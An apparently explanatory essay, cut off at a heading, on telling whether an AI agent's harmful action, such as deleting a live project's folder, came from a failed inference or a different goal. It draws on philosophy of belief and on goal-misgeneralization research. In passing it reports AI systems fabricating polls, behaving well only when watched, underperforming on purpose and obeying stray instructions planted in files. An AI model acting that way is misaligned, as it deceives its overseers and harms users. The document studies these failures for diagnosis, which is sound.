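# Mistaken Inference or a Different Goal: How to Explain an AI System That Acts Against Its Apparent Aim

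## Two explanations for an action that misses its aim

An AI system sometimes acts against a goal it seems to have. The cause could be a mistaken belief or a different goal, so explaining the action requires working out what the system believed and what it wanted together. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people for decades. They call it interpretation, which means working out an agent's beliefs and desires from its conduct, and much of what they found also applies to software.

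Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space without deleting anything a live project uses. The agent has read in one document that project Heron uses folder A7, and elsewhere that Heron is now called Kestrel and that Kestrel is live. The agent then deletes A7.

The deletion may have been an inferential failure, in which the agent had the goal and the information it needed but never connected the two facts to reach the conclusion that would have guided it correctly. Or the different-goal explanation may be right, and the agent reasoned well enough but deleted the folder because its goal was to free up space, without regard for live projects. In that case, the agent was not acting on its apparent goal, which is the goal an observer first ascribes to a system based on its instructions, statements, training or past conduct.

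The agent in the example is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates longer passages by repeating a loop in which a likely token is picked and added to the text, and the model is run again. In an agent, the model writes a command, such as one that lists the contents of a folder. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that use editors, web browsers and file systems in this way, splitting an objective into subgoals, running tests and trying again when a plan fails. Saying that the agent "has read" about Heron therefore means that the words were in the text from which the model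 computed its later commands. It doesn't imply that they influenced the command that deleted A7.

### Belief and desire come as a pair

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in his book *Inquiry* (1984), defined belief and desire together, in a passage that Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes in full. Slightly compressed, the definitions are these:

- An agent desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true in a world where its beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
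- An agent believes that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, in a world where P and its other beliefs were true.

Desire in this sense is relative to belief. An action fits a desire if it would bring about the desired thing were the agent right about everything, so an agent can want something and fail to get it through error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes a cruder theory, on which desiring a thing is just being disposed to bring it about. Critics point out that this theory implies that a person who stutters desires to stutter. It would also imply that if the A7 agent regularly deletes folders that live projects use, it wants to damage live projects, and nobody could call it mistaken.

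Under Stalnaker's definitions, what we can infer about the agent's desires from the deletion depends on which belief we attribute to it. Suppose the agent believes that no live project uses A7. If that belief were true, deleting A7 would free space and harm nothing, which is the result an agent with the user's goal would want. Suppose instead that it believes a live project does use A7. If that belief were true, deleting the folder would still free space, but it would harm a live project. The command and its effect on the disk are the same in both cases.

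| What the agent wants | What it believes about A7 | Would deleting A7 serve the desire, if the belief were true? |
|---|---|---|
| Space, with live projects intact | No live project uses it | Yes |
| Space, with live projects intact | A live project uses it | No |
| Space, whatever the damage | No live project uses it | Yes |
| Space, whatever the damage | A live project uses it | Yes |
| Damage to Kestrel | No live project uses it | No |
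| Damage to Kestrel | A live project uses it | Yes |

The deletion rules out two of these pairs and leaves four. Because an action tests beliefs and desires only in combination, we can't infer a desire from the action alone. This is the holism objection. Goldstein and Levinstein say that for interpreters in this tradition, beliefs and desires come as a "package deal". The third row fits neither explanation neatly, because the agent failed to draw the inference and would not have cared about the answer.

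The same point holds for beliefs and desires that come in degrees. Let *s* be the value the agent places on the extra space, *L* the loss it would see in damaging a live project, and *p* the probability it assigns to a live project using A7. An agent that maximizes expected value deletes the folder when *pL* < *s*. Suppose *s* is 1. A scrupulous agent with *L* = 50 will delete A7 if *p* is 0.01, because the expected loss is then 0.5. A careless agent with *L* = 0.5 will delete it even if *p* is 0.99, because the expected loss is 0.495. From the deletion alone, we can infer only that *pL* is small. Even the careless agent gives live projects some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have a desire and not act on it because she desires something else more. A different-goal explanation therefore requires only that the agent have less regard for live projects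 than the instruction called for, not that it have none.

Seeing more of an agent's conduct helps in choosing between the two explanations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have welfare, describes a strict behavioral test in which an interpreter checks whether an agent's total set of dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. One deletion is a very small sample of that set. An agent that spares forty folders belonging to projects it knows to be live, and then deletes A7, looks different from one that spares none, though even a full record of conduct fits more than one combination of belief and desire.

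The other source of help is the evidence an agent receives. On the second half of Stalnaker's account, which Stanley calls its backward-looking aspect, a belief that P is also a state that an agent is in, under optimal conditions, only when P is the case, and because P is the case. Beliefs are therefore tied to evidence as well as to action, so an interpreter can use the evidence to work out what an agent believes before knowing what it wants. In the A7 case, the log shows that the agent read both documents, so an interpreter could credit it with both facts, hold those beliefs fixed, and then see what desire the deletion expresses. This procedure is sensible, but here it goes wrong almost immediately.

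### If the agent believed everything that follows

It goes wrong because it assumes logical omniscience, the idealization that an agent believes everything that follows from what it believes. Few people would say this of any real agent, but the standard way of modeling belief implies it. That model represents an agent's view as a set of possible worlds, which are all the complete ways things might be that the agent has not ruled out. The agent believes P when P is true in every world in the set. The model applies to the A7 agent as follows.

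1. The first document removes every world in which Heron does not use A7.
2. The second removes every world in which Heron and Kestrel are separate projects, and every world in which Kestrel is not live.
3. In each world that remains, a single project both uses A7 and is live.
4. The agent therefore believes that a live project uses A7.

In this model, an agent that believes the premises already believes the conclusion, without having to infer it. Under the definition of desire, deleting A7 therefore cannot express a desire to leave live projects alone, because the deletion does not leave them alone in any world where the agent's beliefs are true. If the agent was acting on its beliefs at all, it wanted something else, or wanted something else more. The interpreter has concluded that the agent had a different goal without any evidence against an inferential failure, because the model does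 not allow for one.

A different formalism would not obviously fix this. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, trace the result to the backward-looking half of Stalnaker's account. If a state depends on P being true, and P guarantees Q, then the state also depends on Q being true. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, reaches the same result by considering action. Anyone who behaves as if P is true also behaves as if everything P entails is true, so on a purely behavioral account, everyone believes every consequence of their beliefs. Pettit responds by relaxing the account, perhaps by excluding behavior that inattention, illogic or weakness of will has distorted. That alone does not help with the A7 case, because the dispute is about whether inattention distorted the deletion.

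Thinkers with limited time are plainly not logically omniscient. Bjerring and Tang mention first-year students who believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson could look at a note with the answer, which Moriarty has carelessly left within reach. It is obviously reasonable for him to look. But standard decision theory assumes that Watson is certain of every logical truth, including the solution, so it counts the small effort of looking as wasted. An interpreter who applied the theory literally would have to explain his looking by some odd further desire, such as a liking for reading notes. The deletion of A7 invites the same kind of mistake about what an agent wants,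 with worse consequences.

Elga and Rayo show why it is hard to drop the requirement and let agents miss any inference at all. Some failures are too basic to allow. A person who understands the words cannot sensibly be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So we would like to require the obvious inferences and excuse the rest. But suppose a sentence A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If the agent's confidence *q* respects each step, then *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ), so it also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, even if that entailment is far from obvious. Long proofs consist of short steps, so if we represent the agent's whole mind with a single state of confidence, requiring the easy inferences means requiring the hard ones too.

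Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a chess move that allowed an easy checkmate, and asks what situation the player could have had in mind in which the move was safe. No answer is plausible, including one in which the opponent's bishop cannot move. Schwarz concludes that the player had the relevant information but failed to access it. Similarly, the A7 agent could have missed the conclusion that a live project uses A7 without imagining a world in which Heron is Kestrel, Kestrel is live and Heron uses A7, yet no live project does.

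### Belief in fragments

Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that an agent's beliefs are divided into fragments, rather than forming a single state that guides everything the agent does. Different fragments guide different actions, or the same action in different circumstances, and the agent does not automatically combine them. The agent can therefore believe one premise in one fragment and a second premise in another, without believing the conclusion in either.

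Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, tells a story that matches the deletion of A7 closely. A man is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house fails. He decides to go upstairs and check his email on the computer instead. When the computer does not start, he slaps his forehead. He knew that the power was out, he knew that a power cut affects the whole house, and he knew that computers need electricity. Yet going upstairs was a deliberate action, and the only belief that makes sense of it is that the computer would probably work. No unified set of beliefs explains both the trip upstairs and the embarrassment. A theorist who insists on one must, as Egan points out, write off part of the man's behavior as not really guided by belief at all. (Some failures of AI agents may deserve that treatment. An agent that meant to delete A1 and wrote "A7" has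 made a slip, and neither of our two explanations covers it.)

The fragmented account explains why we don't say that the man secretly wanted to stand in front of a dead computer. His desire was the ordinary one, and his action suited the beliefs guiding him at that moment. Elga and Rayo turn this into a rule. We list the conditions in which an agent makes choices, with the probabilities available to it in each, and judge each choice by the probabilities for the condition in which the agent made it. For the A7 agent, the probability that a live project uses the folder might be high while the agent is reading about project names and low while it is going through a list of large folders. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* now has two values, and a scrupulous agent with *L* = 50 can delete the folder at the lower one.

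This matters when questioning an agent after the event. Egan describes Lucille, who says "I don't know" when asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Hearing the name lets her retrieve the information. Similarly, a user who asks the agent "Isn't Heron the old name for Kestrel, and isn't Kestrel live?" will probably get a correct yes, but that answer is poor evidence that the agent had made the connection when it issued the command.

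Fragmentation cannot explain every failed inference, however. Bjerring and Tang give an example with the same structure as ours: an agent knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that rain will mean the cancellation of AC Milan's game, but does not know that the game is off. Fragmentation explains that case. They object that each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so omniscience returns inside it. If the premises and the relevant rules of inference are all in one fragment, the agent has every conclusion that follows, however long the derivation. They think this defeats the strategy as a general account of limited reasoning, and the point looks right for long derivations, since people can fail to finish a proof even with all the axioms in front of them. The A7 inference is short, though, so the objection is more useful there as a warning. If the agent wrote both facts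 about Heron in one line of reasoning and then deleted the folder in the next, there is little reason to claim that it kept them in separate fragments. An interpreter could still propose that it botched a two-step inference with everything in view, but that is a different mistake, and a less likely one in a system that handles such inferences easily elsewhere.

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments, as usually applied, doesn't refer to anything psychological, and Elga and Rayo themselves stay neutral on whether their table of conditions corresponds to any structure in the mind. So "The facts were in separate fragments" is best taken as a description of which information guided which action. We would still need to explain why the two facts stayed apart in a particular system. Values may fragment too. Elga and Rayo note that a fuller version of their model could pair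 each condition with its own values as well as its own probabilities. An agent might put real weight on live projects when a user is discussing them and very little when it is forty steps into a cleanup. It would then have a different goal, but only under certain conditions, and an interpreter who looked only at the agent's conversation would miss it.

### What "wants" and "believes" commit an interpreter to

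Some readers will object that software doesn't want or believe anything. What we commit to by using these words depends on our theory of mind. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) observe in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that ascribing an attitude on this view requires neither consciousness nor any particular kind of internal machinery. Representationalists require more, namely an internal state that represents A7 as being in use and plays the right causal part in producing the agent's commands.

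In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers postpones the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but stipulates this definition without claiming that it captures real belief. We need only a quasi-desire for the A7 case, because even someone certain that software wants nothing still has to predict whether this software will delete the next folder, and the two explanations lead to different predictions.

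A more serious doubt is whether language-model agents behave consistently enough for any assignment of goals to fit. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the gravest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they list features of current agents that contribute to it. The user's prompt sets the agent's goals, and each session starts from a blank slate. Pretraining, fine-tuning, system instructions and the user's request all shape behavior at once, without a clear order of priority, so an apparent goal may be a mix of competing tendencies. Small changes in wording can also alter what the system does.

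Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies, which have different implications for the A7 case. On the first, each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the question about A7 concerns this session alone, and what the same model did for another user last week is weak evidence about it. On the second, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior. That would be a different-goal explanation, and it would apply far beyond A7. The agent would have deleted the folder because a large figure for freed space would please the user, and it would treat live projects with care when that pleased the user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have firm enough dispositions to count as having desires. For an investigator, "It has a different goal" is a claim about a pattern in the system's conduct, and it is empty if no other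 goal predicts that conduct better than the apparent one does.

### Why the choice matters

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do next. If it failed to connect Heron with Kestrel, a reminder beside the folder list should be enough to save the next folder. The agent should also sometimes keep folders it could safely have deleted, because it did not connect a project's name with the news that the project had ended. If the agent cares only about space, the reminder should make little difference, and its errors should tend to free more space. Such an agent might still behave well when doing so doesn't reduce free space, or when it expects someone to check.

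The remedies also differ. For a missed inference, engineers can put the relevant facts in one place, have the agent check a project's current status before each deletion, or use a model that reasons better. These fixes don't give an agent a reason to spare live projects if it had none, and a model that reasons better may only get better at deleting them to free space. If the agent has a different goal, engineers need to change the training or instructions that produced it and, until those changes work, set tighter limits on what it can delete. If the agent cared about live projects all along and only lost track of a name, retraining it to care wastes effort and leaves it just as likely to lose track of the next one.

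Requiring a person to approve every deletion would have saved A7 under either explanation, so this rule is worth adopting while the developers don't know which explanation is right. But it won't help them predict what the agent will do in a task where nobody is there to give approval.

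## First step: state which goal was missed, and whose goal it was

So far we have taken the apparent goal in the A7 case from the user's instruction to free disk space and leave live projects alone. An investigator could instead take it from the developers' training objective, from what the agent said it was doing, or from how it behaved in earlier cleanups. These sources can imply different goals, and deleting A7 may then fail one and achieve another. We therefore need to say which goal we mean before asking why the agent missed it.

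### Four sources for the apparent goal

The deletion was plainly a failure when judged by the instruction. But an instruction is an imperfect guide to what the user wants, because people leave things out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, separates cases where the agent did not follow the developer's explicit instructions from cases where it misjudged what the developer meant. If the user had typed only "free some disk space", deleting A7 would have followed the instruction as written, and we could fault it only for going against a wish the user never expressed. The study also counts a breakdown only when the developer corrects the agent or objects in the conversation, so it would not count the deletion if the user never noticed that A7 was gone.

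The training objective belongs to the developers. Suppose they trained the agent on practice disks and rewarded it for every gigabyte it freed, whatever the folders were for. By that objective, deleting A7 was a success, and missing the link between Heron and Kestrel didn't matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of flaw goal misspecification: the goal a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. Such a reward is good reason to suspect that the agent cares only about space, but it isn't proof, because a system can learn a goal that differs from what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to evolution, which optimized humans for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about maximizing the number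 of their descendants.

The agent's own statements are another source of evidence about its goal. If it wrote "I'll leave live projects alone" at the start of the session, the deletion was a failure by its own stated standard. Such statements are weak evidence, though. *Why did my model do that* describes a model that blew the whistle by email in a test scenario and gave many motives at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behavior more than any other edit, yet ethics was not the motive it cited most often. Some stated goals are also too grand to explain a specific action. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models, when asked what they would pursue if no one controlled them, gave answers including world domination and collecting all data. These answers shift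 when researchers realign the models, so they carry some information, but a goal like world domination doesn't help predict which folder an agent will delete.

The agent's past conduct could fit more than one goal. Suppose the agent had done forty cleanups and never touched a live project's folder. That record fits the user's goal. If none of those disks held a renamed project, it equally fits the narrower goal of keeping any folder whose project name appears on the list of live projects. A7 was filed under a name that was not on that list, so by the narrower goal the agent did nothing wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this situation. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, *U* and *U′*, if in every situation that training covers, the policies that are best for *U* are exactly the policies that are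 best for *U′*. We cannot tell which goal the agent has from its good behavior in those situations, however much of it we see.

The four sources help answer two questions, whether something went wrong and what the agent wanted. We need a standard to judge whether something went wrong, and in the A7 case the best one is the user's instruction, read in light of what the user evidently meant. Any account of what the agent wanted is a hypothesis, and the agent's training, statements and conduct all bear on it. Investigators make mistakes when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other, for example by taking the instruction as proof that the agent had the goal it was given.

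### Users, developers and stray text

The explanation also needs to say whose goal was missed, because the people around an AI system don't always want the same thing. In its research on agent failures in summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) separates harmful compliance, in which a model follows a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues motives of its own. If A7 had belonged to a colleague whose work the user wanted to destroy, an agent that deleted it on request would have met the user's goal and violated the developer's. That would not be a failed inference about what the user wanted, since the agent would have understood the user correctly.

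Sometimes the goal doesn't come from anyone in the conversation. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that type commands into a terminal. While carrying out a user's task, they came across cues relevant to the task and distractors, which were instructions the user had never given, such as an order to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. In a substantial fraction of trials, the agents acted on both and completed the user's task as well as the extra one, so "the agent abandoned the user's goal" would misdescribe most of these failures. If a text file had contained the words "remove A7 before archiving", an agent might have deleted the folder because it was similarly ready to obey whatever it read. That goal differs from the user's, but the agent picked it up only ten minutes earlier and may not have it tomorrow.

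### Trying and failing

AI safety researchers have long distinguished the two explanations by motive. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this by the more specific name "intent alignment". Because the definition covers only motives, an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, lack a relevant fact or fail to foresee a side effect. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. On this view, an A7 agent that lost track of a name is aligned but has a capability failure, while an agent that didn't care about live projects has a misaligned goal.

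Christiano counts an assistant as aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them is still aligned by this definition when the user actually prefers oranges.

Critics raised two early objections. The first was that the split might make some grave problems look less urgent by classing them as failures of competence. A well-meaning AI could still damage people's values, for instance by persuading them with arguments that are wrong but hard to resist. The second was that nobody had said where a mistake about the user's wishes ends and an unrelated goal begins. A system might infer its user's wishes from behavior, apply a bad theory of human psychology, and end up sincerely pursuing something the user would hate. Christiano himself called the definition extremely imprecise.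 The second objection is more troublesome for an investigator, and it comes up again below in the discussion of misread instructions.

### When skill carries over and the goal does not

Christiano's definition doesn't explain how to recognize the difference in a system's behavior. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues became the standard illustration. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the character could reach.

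The trained agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. It kept its skill in the new levels but did not pursue the goal its developers intended, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, which in this game meant dying or getting stuck.

The agent could have learned to run to the right or to head for the end wall. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favors "move right". They also compared the agent with a hypothetical one that couldn't see the coin and would pick it up only by accident. The real agent missed the coin slightly less often, so it was not wholly indifferent to it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, because those levels distinguished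 getting the coin from moving right.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares how probable a stretch of behavior would be from an agent pursuing some reward and from a "device", a fixed policy that isn't optimizing anything. If the agent hypothesis is more probable and the system still earns little of the intended reward, the system has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the old goal location, and only about 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

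A year later, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. "Capable" here means roughly that a little prompting or further training would get the system to do so. Otherwise the failure is one of capability, even if the system seems to be pursuing a different goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully, although it could observe the negative rewards it was receiving.

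This definition requires only that the system's behavior fit a goal, not that the system represent the goal internally. That makes it easy to apply, but a single action can satisfy it too easily. The A7 agent can probably link two names when prompted, and its deletion fit the goal of freeing space but not the user's goal. Under this definition, that could be goal misgeneralization even if the agent had simply overlooked a renaming. To guard against this, Shah and colleagues look for examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible on a non-trivial task, and deleting one folder is not such a task.

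### What later work added and disputed

Most of these older experiments used small networks playing games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) made the test stricter by also scoring its agents on the goal they were suspected of having, which the researchers never used in training. An agent that does badly on the intended goal and well on the suspected one is still skilled. In a maze where agents needed keys to open chests, at most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. The equivalent check on the A7 agent would measure how well it frees space. If it deleted A7 but left several huge folders that were obviously safe to delete, "it only wants space" is also a poor explanation.

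Friedl and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose a training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from one that diverges badly from it elsewhere. Then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even if every piece of feedback was correct. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that agents make the best possible use of their models of the world, which, like logical omniscience, leaves no room for inferential failure. The result is therefore a reason to consider different-goal explanations, but it can't help us choose between them and inferential failure.

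Other researchers doubt that incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal can be separated so cleanly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that set themselves targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that misjudges which targets it can reach will favor bad ones, so one flaw produces both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralisation, with CoinRun as its example, as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data". This is in a sense a failure of inference, but it happened during training. When the trained agent runs past the coin, it isn't failing to work out how to reach its goal.

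Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether failures usually reflect any goal at all. They split a model's error into a systematic part and a part that varies from run to run:

Error = Bias² + Variance

They define the incoherence of the error as the share due to variance, Variance / Error. We could measure it for A7 by running the same cleanup many times and scoring each run 1 if the agent deletes A7 and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent deletes A7 in a fraction *d* of runs, the error is *d*, the squared bias is *d*², and the variance is *d*(1 − *d*), so the incoherence is 1 − *d*. The incoherence is therefore 0.9 for an agent that deletes A7 in 10 runs out of 100, and 0.05 for one that deletes it in 95.

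Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, and found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. This is a reason not to infer a settled purpose from one bad step at the end of a long task. A consistent error doesn't necessarily reveal a different goal either, because an agent may fail to connect Heron with Kestrel every time. Their method also requires a well-defined right answer, and they accept that this limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

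### Knowing and wanting

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They call the result a mistake if the system didn't know its outputs would lead to harm the developer didn't intend. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post on investigating bad behavior by models, adopts the distinction but replaces the developer's intent with the user's. Under its definition, an action is misaligned if the system knowingly violated user intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it. The change matters because a model that knowingly carries out a user's harmful request fits the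 wording of the first definition but not the second.

Both versions test knowledge, and a test of knowledge can give a different result from a test of goals. The table shows the four combinations for A7.

| | The agent infers that a live project uses A7 | The agent misses the inference |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the apparent goal:** space, with live projects intact | It keeps A7 and looks for space elsewhere. Nothing needs explaining. | It deletes A7, and would have kept it had it made the connection. Inferential failure; by the knowledge test, a mistake. |
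| **It has a different goal:** space, whatever the damage | It sees that Kestrel needs A7 and deletes it anyway. Different goal; by the knowledge test, misalignment. | It deletes A7 without realizing that anyone needs it, and would have deleted it regardless. Different goal, but by the knowledge test still a mistake. |

The two tests give different results in the bottom right-hand cell. The agent did not knowingly cause harm this time, so a developer who relies on the knowledge test will record a mistake and overlook the agent's different goal.

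An agent can also knowingly break an instruction to serve the goal behind it. Suppose the disk is minutes from filling up, which would corrupt every live project on it, and the agent deletes A7 to save the rest. Good intentions don't always excuse this. Shah and colleagues describe an imagined system that helps to plan a city, fabricates polls in favor of its own plan and hides the complaints, believing that the residents would agree with it "if they knew better". They rightly count that as misalignment, even though the system believes it is serving the residents.

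How much the knowledge test can settle also depends on what counts as knowing. Shah and colleagues define it very broadly. A system "knows" about a factor behind its harmful output if it could in principle predict that factor, even if it can't put the factor into words and researchers could detect it only by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They contrast this with a system that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. An agent with both documents about Heron in front of it could in principle have predicted that a live project used A7. On the broad reading, it arguably "knew", and the inferential failure becomes misalignment. Yet the same paper attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, which suggests that the failure was a mistake. The broad reading suits developers deciding whether to look for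 the problem inside or outside the model. For the A7 question, the narrower sense is more useful, in which the agent knew only if the conclusion played some part in producing the command.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a yes-or-no answer will often be too crude. *AM-Bench* (2026) grades harmful actions by the reasoning models write down. Three of its questions ask whether the model understood the scenario and its consequences, and a fourth asks whether it justified what it did. Of Gemini 3 Flash's responses, 44.9% were misaligned and showed only partial reasoning, while 9.7% were misaligned and showed full reasoning. These figures show how often an investigator will find a record that contains only part of the knowledge the definition refers to. They don't show that Gemini 3 Flash was mostly confused, because a model may understand more than it writes.

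### The misread instruction

The table leaves out a third explanation for the deletion of A7. Suppose the agent connected Heron with Kestrel and knew that Kestrel was live. It took "anything a live project uses" to mean anything a project has open at this moment, found that no program had a file in A7 open, and deleted the folder. It had all the relevant facts about the disk and reasoned correctly from them. It also wanted to do what the user asked, but it misunderstood the request.

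As in the apples-and-oranges case, the goal has to be stated at the right level. If the apparent goal is "do what the user wants", the agent had that goal but wrongly inferred what the user wanted. If the apparent goal is "spare every folder a live project depends on", the agent was pursuing something else. Both descriptions are accurate, and two investigators could argue for a long time without noticing that they had chosen different ones. Treating the misread instruction as its own category avoids this. The agent that misread its instruction was mistaken about the goal itself, whereas the agent that missed the renaming had the right goal and was mistaken about what would achieve it.

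The terms used in the literature don't show whether a system made a mistaken inference or had a different goal. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that reads an unclear instruction about overdue payment requests as an order to pay them automatically. The user might equally have wanted to reject the requests or just hear about them, and the agent should have asked. The paper calls this "clearly misaligned", but under Christiano's definition the agent could have been aligned and misjudged whether to ask. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) uses "confusion" for a gap between the goal a person intended and the goal the system actually has, which this report calls a different goal. In Young's example, the owner of a gardening system wants a natural-looking garden of native plants, but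 the system plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and proudly explains how beautiful they are. Young contrasts it with a second system that knows what its owner wants, plants native flowers when someone is watching, and lets the garden revert to grass afterwards.

The tulip planter may have misread "beautiful", or it may have a different goal from its owner's. The story fits both explanations, which raises the critics' question of where misunderstanding ends. A workable way to tell is to see how the system responds to a correction. If the owner says "I meant wild-looking" and the hexagons disappear, the system had misread the request, but if it agrees and keeps planting hexagons, then hexagons are its goal. Several alarming cases have turned out to be misreadings of this kind, including one in which the model DeepSeek R1 often took documentation about the consequences of scoring too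 well as an instruction to underperform.

For A7, the correction has to match the suspected error. Telling the agent that "uses" includes files nobody has open would help if it had misread the instruction, but not if it had never noticed that Heron had become Kestrel.

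## Deciding how much rationality to presume

To say that the A7 agent lost track of a name, we have to assume that it reasons fairly well the rest of the time. If we assume that it reasons perfectly, we rule that explanation out before looking at any evidence, as in the possible-worlds model. If we assume nothing about its reasoning, we can explain the deletion by any goal we like. Philosophers have proposed several rules, called principles of charity, for how much truth, rationality or good sense to presume in an agent, and these rules lead to different conclusions about A7.

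### Charity, humanity and the intentional stance

Siantonas (2023) traces the principle of charity to the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who introduced it in 1959 as a rule about names. Wilson proposed that a speaker means by "Caesar" whichever person makes the most of the speaker's statements about Caesar true. Donald Davidson applied the idea to everything a speaker believes, and later divided it into two principles. An interpreter following his principle of coherence looks for a fair degree of logical consistency in the agent's thoughts. The principle of correspondence adds the assumption that the agent is responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in its place. Davidson also extended the presumption to values. In a line quoted in Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he looks for a theory that finds the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and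 a lover of the good".

For A7, these presumptions conflict, because crediting an agent with knowledge can make its goals look worse. By correspondence, we presume the agent learned that Heron uses A7 and that Heron is now Kestrel, a live project, since any careful reader would have. By coherence, we presume it didn't also believe that no live project uses A7, because that contradicts what it had read. So it knew the folder was in use, and since it deleted the folder anyway, it can't have been much of a lover of the good.

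In 1973 Richard Grandy objected that crediting people with as many true beliefs as possible gives silly results when a mistake is easy to understand. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul is obviously talking about the man in front of him, and he is wrong. To make his remark true, we would have to take it to be about the man in the garden.

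Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, is to ascribe beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world in much the way ours do. In practice, this means ascribing errors we could understand making. Most people who have cleaned up a shared drive can imagine deleting Kestrel's folder because it was still filed under Heron. But they can also imagine a contractor paid by the gigabyte who deletes whatever is largest. So the principle supports explaining the A7 case as a mistake only if nothing in the agent's training or instructions gave it a similar incentive.

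Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For A7, we would predict that the agent keeps the folder. When the prediction fails, we can revise the beliefs or desires we ascribed. We can also move to Dennett's design stance and explain the behavior by how the system is built and where it broke down.

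Dennett discussed a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change, and doubted that there is always a fact about exactly which false belief explains such an error. The boy might have subtracted wrongly, misjudged a coin or not thought about the sum at all. We may likewise be unable to say whether the A7 agent believed that Heron was defunct, believed that nobody owned A7, or had no view on the matter. We could still have good reason to call the deletion a mistake.

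### Where Lewis's two principles pull apart

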